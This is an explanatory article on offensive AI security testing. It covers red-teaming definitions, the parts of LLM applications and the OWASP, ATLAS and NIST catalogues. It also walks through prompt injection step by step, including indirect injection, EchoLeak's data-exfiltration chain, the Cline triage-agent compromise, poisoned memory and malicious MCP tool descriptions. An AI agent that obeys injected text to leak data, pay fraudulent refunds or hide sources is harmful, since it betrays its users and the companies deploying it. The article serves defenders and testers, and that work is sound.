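# Offensive AI Security: Testing LLM Applications, Agents and Data Pipelines as a Profession

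## What does an offensive AI security tester test, and for what?

Offensive AI security means attacking AI systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Most of the work concerns software built around large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and AI assistants. The system's owner agrees in writing what the tester may attack, and the tester reports what went wrong and how to fix it. The work draws on ordinary security testing and on research into attacks on machine learning. Training companies now offer exams in it as a separate specialism, such as EC-Council's Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP).

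This activity is usually called AI red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency took up the idea in the 1980s to test classified computer systems. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

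The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. This definition leaves out the adversary, who matters most in security work. A tighter definition is authorised adversarial testing of an AI system to find ways of making it fail or cause harm. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that people often use the term for all kinds of AI testing, although red teaming is only one phase of a larger process.

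### Neighbouring kinds of test

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an agreed set of systems, within agreed limits, that ends in a report of weaknesses. Unlike a scan or a checklist, it has to prove that an attacker with stated access could use the weakness, and to what effect (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*). Traditionally the proof is a compromised resource, such as a stolen password, a copied database or a server under the tester's control.

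An attacker can make an AI system fail without compromising any of its resources. Allahbakhsh and his co-authors give the example of an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security analysts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst hears of it. The researchers therefore propose counting as penetration any behaviour that an attacker can feasibly induce and that defeats a purpose the system exists to serve, under a stated threat model (an account of who the attacker is and what they can reach). This definition still covers compromised servers but excludes wrong answers that no attacker provoked, which keeps a test report from filling up with ordinary mistakes. Because a model may respond differently to the same input twice, a finding may have to give a success rate where a classical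 report would give one reliable chain of steps.

Experts disagree about how much of conventional security testing carries over to AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, in which a team imitates a real adversary against a live organisation. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none covered the usual preparatory stages, such as agreeing terms or scanning for weak points. The review counted only what was written up, which may differ from what teams do. Those who disagree hold that AI systems are different in kind, and that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast. They want separate centres for reporting AI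 flaws and separate bounty schemes.

Sinha and colleagues' view fits whole applications better, because actual attacks combine manipulating the model with exploiting the software around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft operation in which testers used manipulated text to learn which internal functions an application had and to make the model write a script calling them. They then ran the script to extract private user data. To find the whole attack, a tester would have had to examine both the model, where it began, and the software, where the script extracted the data.

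A benchmark evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and produces a score, so that one model can be compared with another. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, such a set can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of, while a red team looks for new ones and changes its approach according to what it finds. A model's score also reflects little about where the model is used. The same LLM could help with short stories or summarise patient records, and the second use carries much more risk.

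Offensive security testing is hardest to separate from red teaming for harmful content, which tests whether a model will produce material such as hate speech or encouragement to self-harm. Microsoft's team does both and separates them by impact, counting stolen data or misused privileges as security and illegal or harmful content as safety. The typical attacks also differ. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, usually typed by the person who wants the result. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against the intent of the application's owner or user, so the victim is someone other than the attacker. But a security tester may use a jailbreak as a step towards stealing data. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, likewise found that the boundaries between conventional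 red teaming, audits for discrimination and checks on content are increasingly blurred.

The phrase "offensive AI" can also mean using AI to attack other things. The certification body GIAC offers a credential in this, the GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA). Its syllabus covers deepfakes, phishing emails, AI-written malware, and automated searching for information about a target. Candidates must also be able to tell "adversarial" from "offensive" AI. Like people who test AI, they learn to write prompts that get past a model's guardrails, but they do it to obtain malware. A person with the GOAA has shown skill at attacking networks and people with AI's help, but not necessarily at testing a company's chatbot.

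### The parts of an LLM application

A fictional company has an AI assistant on its customer-support mailbox. The assistant reads customers' emails, searches internal documents, writes replies and can issue refunds of up to $200. The company took a ready-made model for it and trained that model further (fine-tuned it) on old support tickets.

The model is a very large set of learned numbers that takes in text and produces a continuation. By itself it can do nothing else. The LLM application consists of the instructions, data sources and tools around the model, and the code that joins them. When an email arrives, that code assembles one long input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions on tone, refund policy and what the assistant must not reveal. The email follows, along with any relevant documents and the results of earlier steps. Everything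 the model is to take into account has to fit in a limited space called the context window. The input therefore mixes the company's instructions with a stranger's email, both in natural language, and Allahbakhsh and his co-authors identify this mixture as what prompt injection exploits.

The documents come from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of passages from refund policies, product manuals and internal notes. Most stores index each passage by a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the code can find passages close in meaning to the customer's question even when the wording differs. Fetching documents and placing them in the input before the model answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

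Tools are functions that the model can call, here to search documents, send mail and pay refunds. The model only writes a request in a set format, and ordinary code executes it with whatever permissions the company has given that code. An application that chooses and carries out a series of actions in this way is an agent, so the support assistant is a simple one. The US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, defines agents in much the same way, by their task planning and use of external tools.

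Many agents also have memory, which consists of notes that the application saves from one conversation and inserts into later ones. Suppose this one keeps notes on returning customers. Its training data includes both the large body of text that the model's developer used and the company's own tickets. Much of the system comes from outside the company, including the original model, dozens of software packages, and perhaps another firm's server that connects the assistant to the payment system. Such servers increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.

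### Where the support assistant can be attacked

A tester looks first for trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The support assistant has at least seven.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What an attacker could want there |
|---|---|---|
| Customer email into the model's input | Text from anyone who knows the support address | Control over what the assistant does next |
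| Internal documents into the model's input | Passages by staff, contractors or suppliers | A false policy that the assistant repeats to every customer who asks |
| Memory into later conversations | Notes on earlier exchanges | Influence that outlasts a single email |
| Model to refund tool | A request to pay | Money, in sums of $200 or less |
| Model to outgoing mail | A reply in the company's name | Other customers' details, the hidden instructions, or a malicious link sent to a customer |
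| Old tickets into the fine-tuned model | Text that past customers wrote | Behaviour planted before launch, or personal data that the model has memorised |
| Suppliers into the company's systems | Models, packages and servers | Passwords, or control of the machines, possibly at many companies at once |

Some rows of the table are easier to attack than others. Anyone can try the first for free, while planting something in the training data takes patience and some luck about which tickets the company will use. An attacker can also combine rows. Control over the model's next step is of little use to a thief until it reaches the refund tool or the outgoing mail, so a tester traces paths through the table and does not stop at the first boundary that fails. For example, the $200 limit caps each refund but not the number of refunds, and fifty $200 refunds come to $10,000. Whether the payment code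 counts refunds per customer or per day is an ordinary software question, and in this system it may matter more than anything about the model.

The refund tool could make the assistant what security engineers have long called a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Because the assistant is allowed to pay refunds, a fraudulent refund would appear in the logs as a normal payment by an authorised system.

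A tester has to choose which of these many boundaries to test first. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage that would matter and working backwards to the routes that could lead to it. For the support assistant, that means testing whether it can be made to issue refunds that aren't owed or disclose customer data to the wrong people before testing whether it can be tricked into writing a rude poem.

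### The shared lists and catalogues

Testers describe their findings in terms that other people can look up, most of which come from four publications. Courses such as COASP also use these publications.

The two best known come from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks for developers and security managers who need to know what to worry about first. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (an application with more power to act than it needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use that runs up costs or exhausts the service), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in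 the retrieval store), and improper output handling. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, all ten categories carry over from the 2025 edition, eight in new positions. "Hidden context exposure", which older reports call "system prompt leakage", now covers any background text an attacker can read back.

OWASP says it checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for this edition. That is better than opinion alone, though incident records include only what somebody noticed and reported. An industry-wide ranking also doesn't show which risk is greatest for a particular company.

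The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a separate list for systems that act on their own. OWASP released it in December 2025 as the 2026 edition, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by a financial-industry software foundation, includes agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents. These risks hardly arise when a chatbot only answers a question.

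MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers behave towards AI systems, published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It covers attackers' tactics (the stages of an attack), the techniques they use at each stage, countermeasures, and case studies. It helps testers plan realistic attacks and defenders recognise them. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used it to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and find the techniques that attackers could not do without. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, and that one project alone contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques for the November 2025 version, but such counts go out of date quickly, so a report that cites ATLAS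 ought to name the version it used.

MITRE's older and better-known catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on computer systems in general, including attacks that use AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. GOAA holders would be familiar with this kind of attack.

NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy meant to give people who write standards and assess risks a common language. It separates predictive AI, such as an image classifier, from generative AI, then sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goals for generative systems include making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information and putting the system to forbidden uses. The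 March 2025 edition is still current. It is voluntary guidance, and it leaves out failures that involve no attacker.

Suppose a customer's email makes the support assistant pay a refund that isn't owed. In the OWASP list for LLM applications, this is prompt injection, and also excessive agency if the assistant didn't need to pay refunds unsupervised. In the agentic list, it is ASI01, agent goal hijack. In ATLAS, it is AML.T0051, LLM prompt injection, which a defender can use to identify what the attacker did. NIST calls it indirect prompt injection with the goal of violating the system's integrity; "indirect" means the instructions were in content the model read and did not come from the user. The four labels don't cover how often the attack worked or how much money was paid out, so the tester has to report both.

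## Why does prompt injection work?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single sequence of text, and no rule inside the model determines which parts to follow as instructions. The support assistant's code keeps the company's instructions, the customer's email and the refund policy separate only until the model starts processing them.

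### How separate messages become one sequence

Take a customer who writes that her kettle has stopped working. The assistant produces its reply in four steps.

1. The code draws up a list of messages and labels each one with a role. The company's standing instructions get the role "system", and the task of answering the email gets "user". The email and the warranty page get "tool", because the assistant's mail and search tools supplied them.
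2. A chat template, which is a formatting recipe that comes with the model, joins all the messages into one string. It puts a marker where each role's text begins, and a last marker that opens the assistant's turn.
3. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a number. The markers become tokens as well.
4. The model calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. The code adds that token to the end and runs the model again, and so on until the reply is complete.

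A chat model learns what the markers mean by training on conversations formatted with them, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The guide shows two models that were fine-tuned from the same original but use different markers. Each would perform much worse with the other's markers. If the code leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

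Operating systems enforce privileges more strictly than language models do, refusing certain operations to ordinary programs whatever those programs contain. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. The label "tool", which marks text as a tool's output, is one token among thousands, and its influence depends on what the model learned in training.

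An outsider usually can't insert the real role markers, since the application's code adds them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that an attacker doesn't need them. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text. The training data consisted of identical web passages wrapped in each role's markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers' effect. The researchers then relabelled real users' messages as tool output. If the markers alone determined the role, the probes should have classified these messages as tool output. Across four models, they still assigned a 76–88% probability to user text, apparently because the messages read like something a user would write.

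In another experiment, the researchers hid the same command in web pages, framed in 212 different ways, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time where the probes rated it least like user text, and 70% of the time where they rated it most like user text. In the four models probed, a text's style had more influence than its label. These models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

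### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Testers sort these attacks by who wrote the text and whose rules it breaks. Suppose the company also puts its assistant in a chat window on its website. A customer tells the assistant to drop the house style and answer in limericks, and it does. This is direct prompt injection, because the application's user wrote the instruction and it conflicts with the company's instructions.

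Suppose a supplier adds a sentence to a kettle manual telling any assistant that reads it to recommend descaling on Tuesdays. Every customer who asks about that kettle then gets this advice, though none of them did anything unusual. This is indirect prompt injection, and it requires access only to a document the assistant will fetch, not to the assistant itself.

In a jailbreak, a customer might get the full lyrics of a copyrighted pop song by wrapping the request in a story, even though the model's developer trained it not to reproduce them. The company's instructions don't mention songs. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any instruction in the input, so an application can enforce all its own rules and still fail a jailbreak test.

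Customer emails are a borderline case between direct and indirect injection. NIST labeled the fraudulent refund email "indirect", but the customer is in a sense using the assistant, so another tester might call the injection direct. A report should therefore state who wrote the text and how it reached the model.

### From a translation trick to a security problem

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence told the model to write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the sentence, even when his prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that it was a security flaw because people were already building products by adding customers'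 text to their own instructions. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and post a threat to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In all these cases the attacker typed directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks in which the attacker writes something that another person's assistant reads later, which they called indirect prompt injection. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with search, email, an address book and memory, and also tested two real products.

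One was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Hidden text in the page made Bing Chat give false summaries, leave out a named newspaper as a source, deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and try to get the user to reveal their name. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a jailbreak, but similar text got through when it came from a page. In the mock applications, an injected email made the assistant forward the injection to everyone in the address book. Another injection was saved in memory and took effect again in a later session.

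The other real product was the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, where the attack worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs. The researchers used pages on their own machines to avoid planting anything in public. They gave no success rates, so their results show what was possible in early 2023 but not how often the attack would have worked. They noted that most of their injections were first drafts, spelling mistakes included.

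### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison chose the name because the attack resembled SQL injection, which web developers had fought since the 1990s. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command and perhaps delete a table. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

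Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with separate channels for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to much the same view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that comparing the two misleads people who know web security. A database engine executes instructions and stores or retrieves data, so a fix can enforce a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction. Marking the data, or training the model to give it less weight, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and calls the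 model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy" of older security writing.

The comparison still explains the cause of the flaw, since in both cases a developer inserts a stranger's text into a set of instructions. It doesn't extend to the remedy, partly for a reason David C doesn't give. A name in a database query never needs to be treated as an instruction, but the customer with the broken kettle may ask for a refund or a reply in Spanish, and the assistant is meant to act on such requests. Wallace and colleagues concede that a model that ignored every instruction from a less trusted source would be safe from injection but much less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore describes a harder task, in which a system has to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which to follow. The paper lists a precise definition of the separation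 between instructions and data as an open research question.

A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims to prove mathematically that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented where a model represents instructions and data in the same way and nothing outside the model enforces a division. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention, and a company may be satisfied if attacks almost never succeed. The proof also leaves room for other designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions blocks of data that a model could read but not obey, and separate software that decides which content may authorise an action. According to the survey, the markers and warnings in use today are good practice but not a hard security boundary.

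### Can training teach a model whose orders count?

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that training can narrow the gap a good deal. They ranked the system message above the user and the user above tools, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic examples. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted, or to refuse if it couldn't go on. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data contained none, so the model had learned more than a list of known attacks. It also refused some harmless requests.

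Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues applied this training to a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, in *IH-Challenge* (2026). They used four ranks, with the application's developer now between system and user. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a maths tutor not to give answers away, and a pupil begs for one. A model that respects the ranking offers a hint. During training, a second model kept devising new conflicts, and a short program checked whether each reply followed the higher-ranked instruction.

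The team then recruited 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, despite making more attempts per task against the retrained model (about 52, compared with 33). This is better evidence than a score on a fixed set of attacks, because the attackers could adapt. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret, which are quite different from an assistant reading a stranger's email. When the researchers trained another model specifically to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

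Ye and colleagues think that current defences mostly memorise what known attacks look like, without fixing the confusion about roles. Guo and colleagues' gains against unfamiliar attacks are evidence against the simplest version of that claim. But Ye's team didn't probe the retrained GPT-5-Mini, so the two papers don't show whether it got better at telling roles apart or only at spotting attacks.

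Other work tries to improve the markers or refine the ranking. *LTBD* (2026) describes four learned markers that enclose the trusted instruction and the untrusted data, without changing the model. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published method trained more than three or four ranks. The support assistant could benefit from more ranks, because an internal refund policy deserves more trust than a supplier's manual, even though both arrive through the same search tool.

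All of this makes an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a correctly written parameterised query stops every malicious name. In Guo and colleagues' test, 0.4% of single attempts against the retrained model succeeded. If each email to the support assistant independently had the same chance, an attacker could send 250 for free and have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### What can leak from the input

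The system prompt is in the same sequence as the customer's question, so the model can copy from it as easily as from anything else. Willison extracted his own test prompt in 2022, and IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Bing Chat to reveal its instructions. Telling the model to keep its prompt secret offers only limited protection, because that instruction is also text in the sequence.

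The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what it contained. Rules about tone are of little use to an attacker, but Wallace and colleagues point out that a prompt may hold business logic or even passwords, and that knowing it helps with other attacks. If the support assistant's prompt said that refunds under $50 need no receipt, a fraudster who read it would know to claim less than $50. A tester should also compare any leaked text with the original, since a model asked for its instructions can generate plausible but false ones.

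Prompts can leak without an attack. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns that this text may reveal rules from the developer's instructions and says developers shouldn't show it to end users.

Everything else in the context window is exposed in the same way. If the code loads a customer's whole household account to answer a question about one kettle, the model can repeat any of it. So a tester wants to know what the application puts into the input, as well as what the model is instructed to withhold.

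### When other software trusts what the model wrote

An attacker may have influenced any text the model writes, yet the software that receives it often treats it as the company's own. OWASP calls this flaw improper output handling. Suppose staff review the assistant's draft replies on an internal web page. A customer's email could lead the model to include code in a draft. If the page inserts the draft without changing it, the employee's browser runs the code with the employee's access. The model is a new route for an attack that web testers know as cross-site scripting.

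Applications that use a model to query databases have a similar problem. In 2022, Willison was experimenting with prompts that turned plain questions into SQL. Parameterised queries give little protection in such applications because the model writes the whole command, not just the values in it. Anyone who can steer the model can then choose the command, within the database account's permissions.

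Even a link in a model's output can do harm. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat would write links whose visible text hid the real address. One of their attacks was designed to make the chatbot get the user's name and put it in such an address, so that clicking the link would send the name to the attacker. When a model's output triggers tools, David C advises judging the damage as if the attacker could use those tools directly.

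Many of these faults have ordinary fixes because browsers and databases, unlike language models, separate code from data. The staff page can show every draft as plain text, which stops any code in it from running, even if a customer's email can still make the model write that code. The database account can have read-only access to a few tables.

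## What can an attacker do when the model can use tools?

An attacker who gets an agent to read their text may be able to make it do anything its tools allow. A model without tools can only write something false or harmful, and somebody still has to act on it.

### How hostile text enters an agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads everything in its context window, chooses the next step and writes a request for a tool. The application's code runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the model reads the whole window again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the code reaches a limit.

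Suppose a customer emails the support assistant to say that her kettle arrived cracked. The model reads the email and requests a search for the warranty. It reads the warranty page and requests her order record, then reads the record and requests a $40 refund. After reading the payment tool's confirmation, it writes a reply.

At almost every turn, the model may read some text that an outsider wrote. The customer wrote the email, a supplier may have written the warranty page, and the order record may include delivery notes that the customer typed at checkout. Text that enters the context window at one turn normally stays there for later turns, so a sentence in the delivery notes can affect both the refund and the reply.

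An attacker needs to control only one of these places. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The model could usually change just a single tool result or a few unimportant files, and never the user's instructions. It still found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Some of its attacks were pictures, including a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it, drawn for an agent that reads images.

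An attacker can also plant a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md, which many programming agents look for in the folder where they are working. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security says it found a malicious one, disguised as engineering notes, in a customer's Downloads folder. The firm reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It couldn't establish how the file got there but suspects a website placed it through the browser. Training a model to distrust tool results may not help much here, because the agent is supposed to follow such files.

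### Why does the agent's request go through?

Access controls usually check whether the program making a request has permission to make it. When the support assistant requests a refund, the payment service checks the assistant's credentials, finds them valid and pays. Nothing in the request shows whether the refund policy or a fraudster's email prompted it. The assistant acts as a confused deputy, letting the fraudster use its permissions without logging in or stealing a password, so he never faces the checks that would stop him.

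Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares the model to a "set-uid" program on a Unix computer. Such a program runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, so an ordinary user can do one task that requires administrator rights, such as changing a password. Careful programmers keep these programs small and make them check every input strictly. But an agent accepts any sentence in any language, and its owner usually wants it to do many different things.

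The damage depends on whose permissions the agent has. If an assistant can open only the files that the employee using it can open, a successful attack exposes only those files. The support assistant uses a single company account for all customers, so an email from one customer could expose every other customer's records.

### When can an attacker steal data?

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

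- The agent can read private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

The support assistant meets all three conditions because it can read customer records, read strangers' emails and send mail. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft. For example, an assistant that can read and answer strangers' emails but can't open customer records has little data worth stealing.

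The way to get data out is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it needn't be a tool made to send data. Any tool that requests a web page can carry data out in the address it requests. The address of an image that the user's browser loads, or of a link that the user clicks, can do the same.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the model could send collected data to an attacker. The model could still follow the attacker's instructions after such a fix.

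A vendor can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves, and Willison complains that MCP encourages them to. One server may read private files while another fetches web pages, and neither supplier knows about the other. Sometimes a single server is enough for an attack. GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, offers an MCP server that could read public bug reports, read private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file a bug report containing instructions, and an agent that read it could copy private information into a public proposal.

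Willison's conditions cover only data theft. Issuing a fraudulent refund or deleting a folder requires neither private data nor a hidden way of sending it. A tester who finds one of the three conditions missing still has to check what else the tools can do.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending one email. Ravia, who led the group, named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

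1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft has a classifier for catching prompt injections, but this email reads like instructions to its human recipient and never mentions AI, so the classifier misses it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something unrelated, such as the rules on leave, and Copilot searches for relevant passages. The attacker's email is long and covers many common office topics, so part of it is likely to match. Copilot puts that part into the model's input beside internal documents.
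3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its context window and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server. It also leaves the email out of its list of sources, as the email asked.
4. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but it recognises only the usual way of writing them. This address is in a less common notation and stays in.
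5. The address is that of an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without waiting for a click.
6. The browser may load images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetches any address that it receives. The request therefore passes through Microsoft to the attacker's server and delivers the data.

Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything, although they do have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Only step 3 depends on the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Steps 4 and 6 exploit mistakes that a web tester could have found without knowing anything about language models, and fixing either mistake would have stopped the automatic theft.

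Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft fully fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral also say that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though users then lose some useful answers. Neither change improves the model's ability to identify whose instructions it is reading.

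Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Neither score measures how often the attack worked, and Ravia gives no success rate. In *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that existed long before language models.

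Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had lost data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack that also used email to steal data from Copilot. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click a link.

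A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the agent made the visit from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there was no evidence of real victims.

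### Cline

In February 2026, an unauthorised software release reached thousands of people. It followed a flaw in a separate agent that the developers of Cline, an AI programming assistant, used to sort bug reports. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company set up an automated job in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude analysed every new report on Cline's GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked, so instructions in a report's title could become commands.

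The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache (a store of files kept for reuse) with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could replace files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them, and then take the credentials that the release job held for publishing Cline. A tester who checked only the sorting job's own permissions would have judged it almost harmless.

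The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but the company did nothing until he published it on 9 February. The company then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used the exposed credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE had studied that month. That version stayed up for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package several times.

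The unauthorised version contained no malicious code. Khan argues in *Clinejection* that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers, because the stolen credentials also worked for Cline's main releases. Rizwan says an attacker could have got in through the bug report, but doesn't establish that whoever published the release did so. He calls the design "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A shell is a program that runs typed commands.

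### Memory, tool descriptions and messages from other agents

**Poisoned memory.** An agent with memory can store an attacker's text and act on it weeks later. Suppose an email gets the support assistant to save a note that the finance department has exempted a customer from showing receipts. When the customer later requests a refund, the application adds the note to the model's input as background. That day's log shows an ordinary request and a refund that followed the notes, so to find this weakness, a tester has to plant the text in one conversation and look for its effect in another.

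*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken agents in four ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. An attacker may be able to alter an agent's memory without persuading it to save anything. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises work by Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies run agents. The researchers used prompt injection to make one publicly accessible agent reveal its temporary credentials. By default, these gave access to every other agent in the same account and region, including permission to alter their long-term memory.

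**Misleading tool descriptions.** An MCP server describes each of its tools in ordinary language. The application adds these descriptions to the model's input so that the model can choose a tool and fill in its request. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions and can use them to give the model instructions.

Suppose the company connects its assistant to a parcel-tracking server, and the tool's description requires every request to include the customer's home address and recent orders "for verification". The model fills in those fields as it would for any other tool, and the server's owner receives the data. Inspecting the server's code may reveal nothing wrong, since the tool does track parcels. The description can do harm even if the model never uses the tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all its connected tools, and a sentence in this one could change how it uses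 the mail tool.

The server's owner may also rewrite the description after the company has approved it. A tester should read the descriptions exactly as the model receives them and check whether the application detects changes to them. Servers may also contain malicious code, but that is a supply-chain problem.

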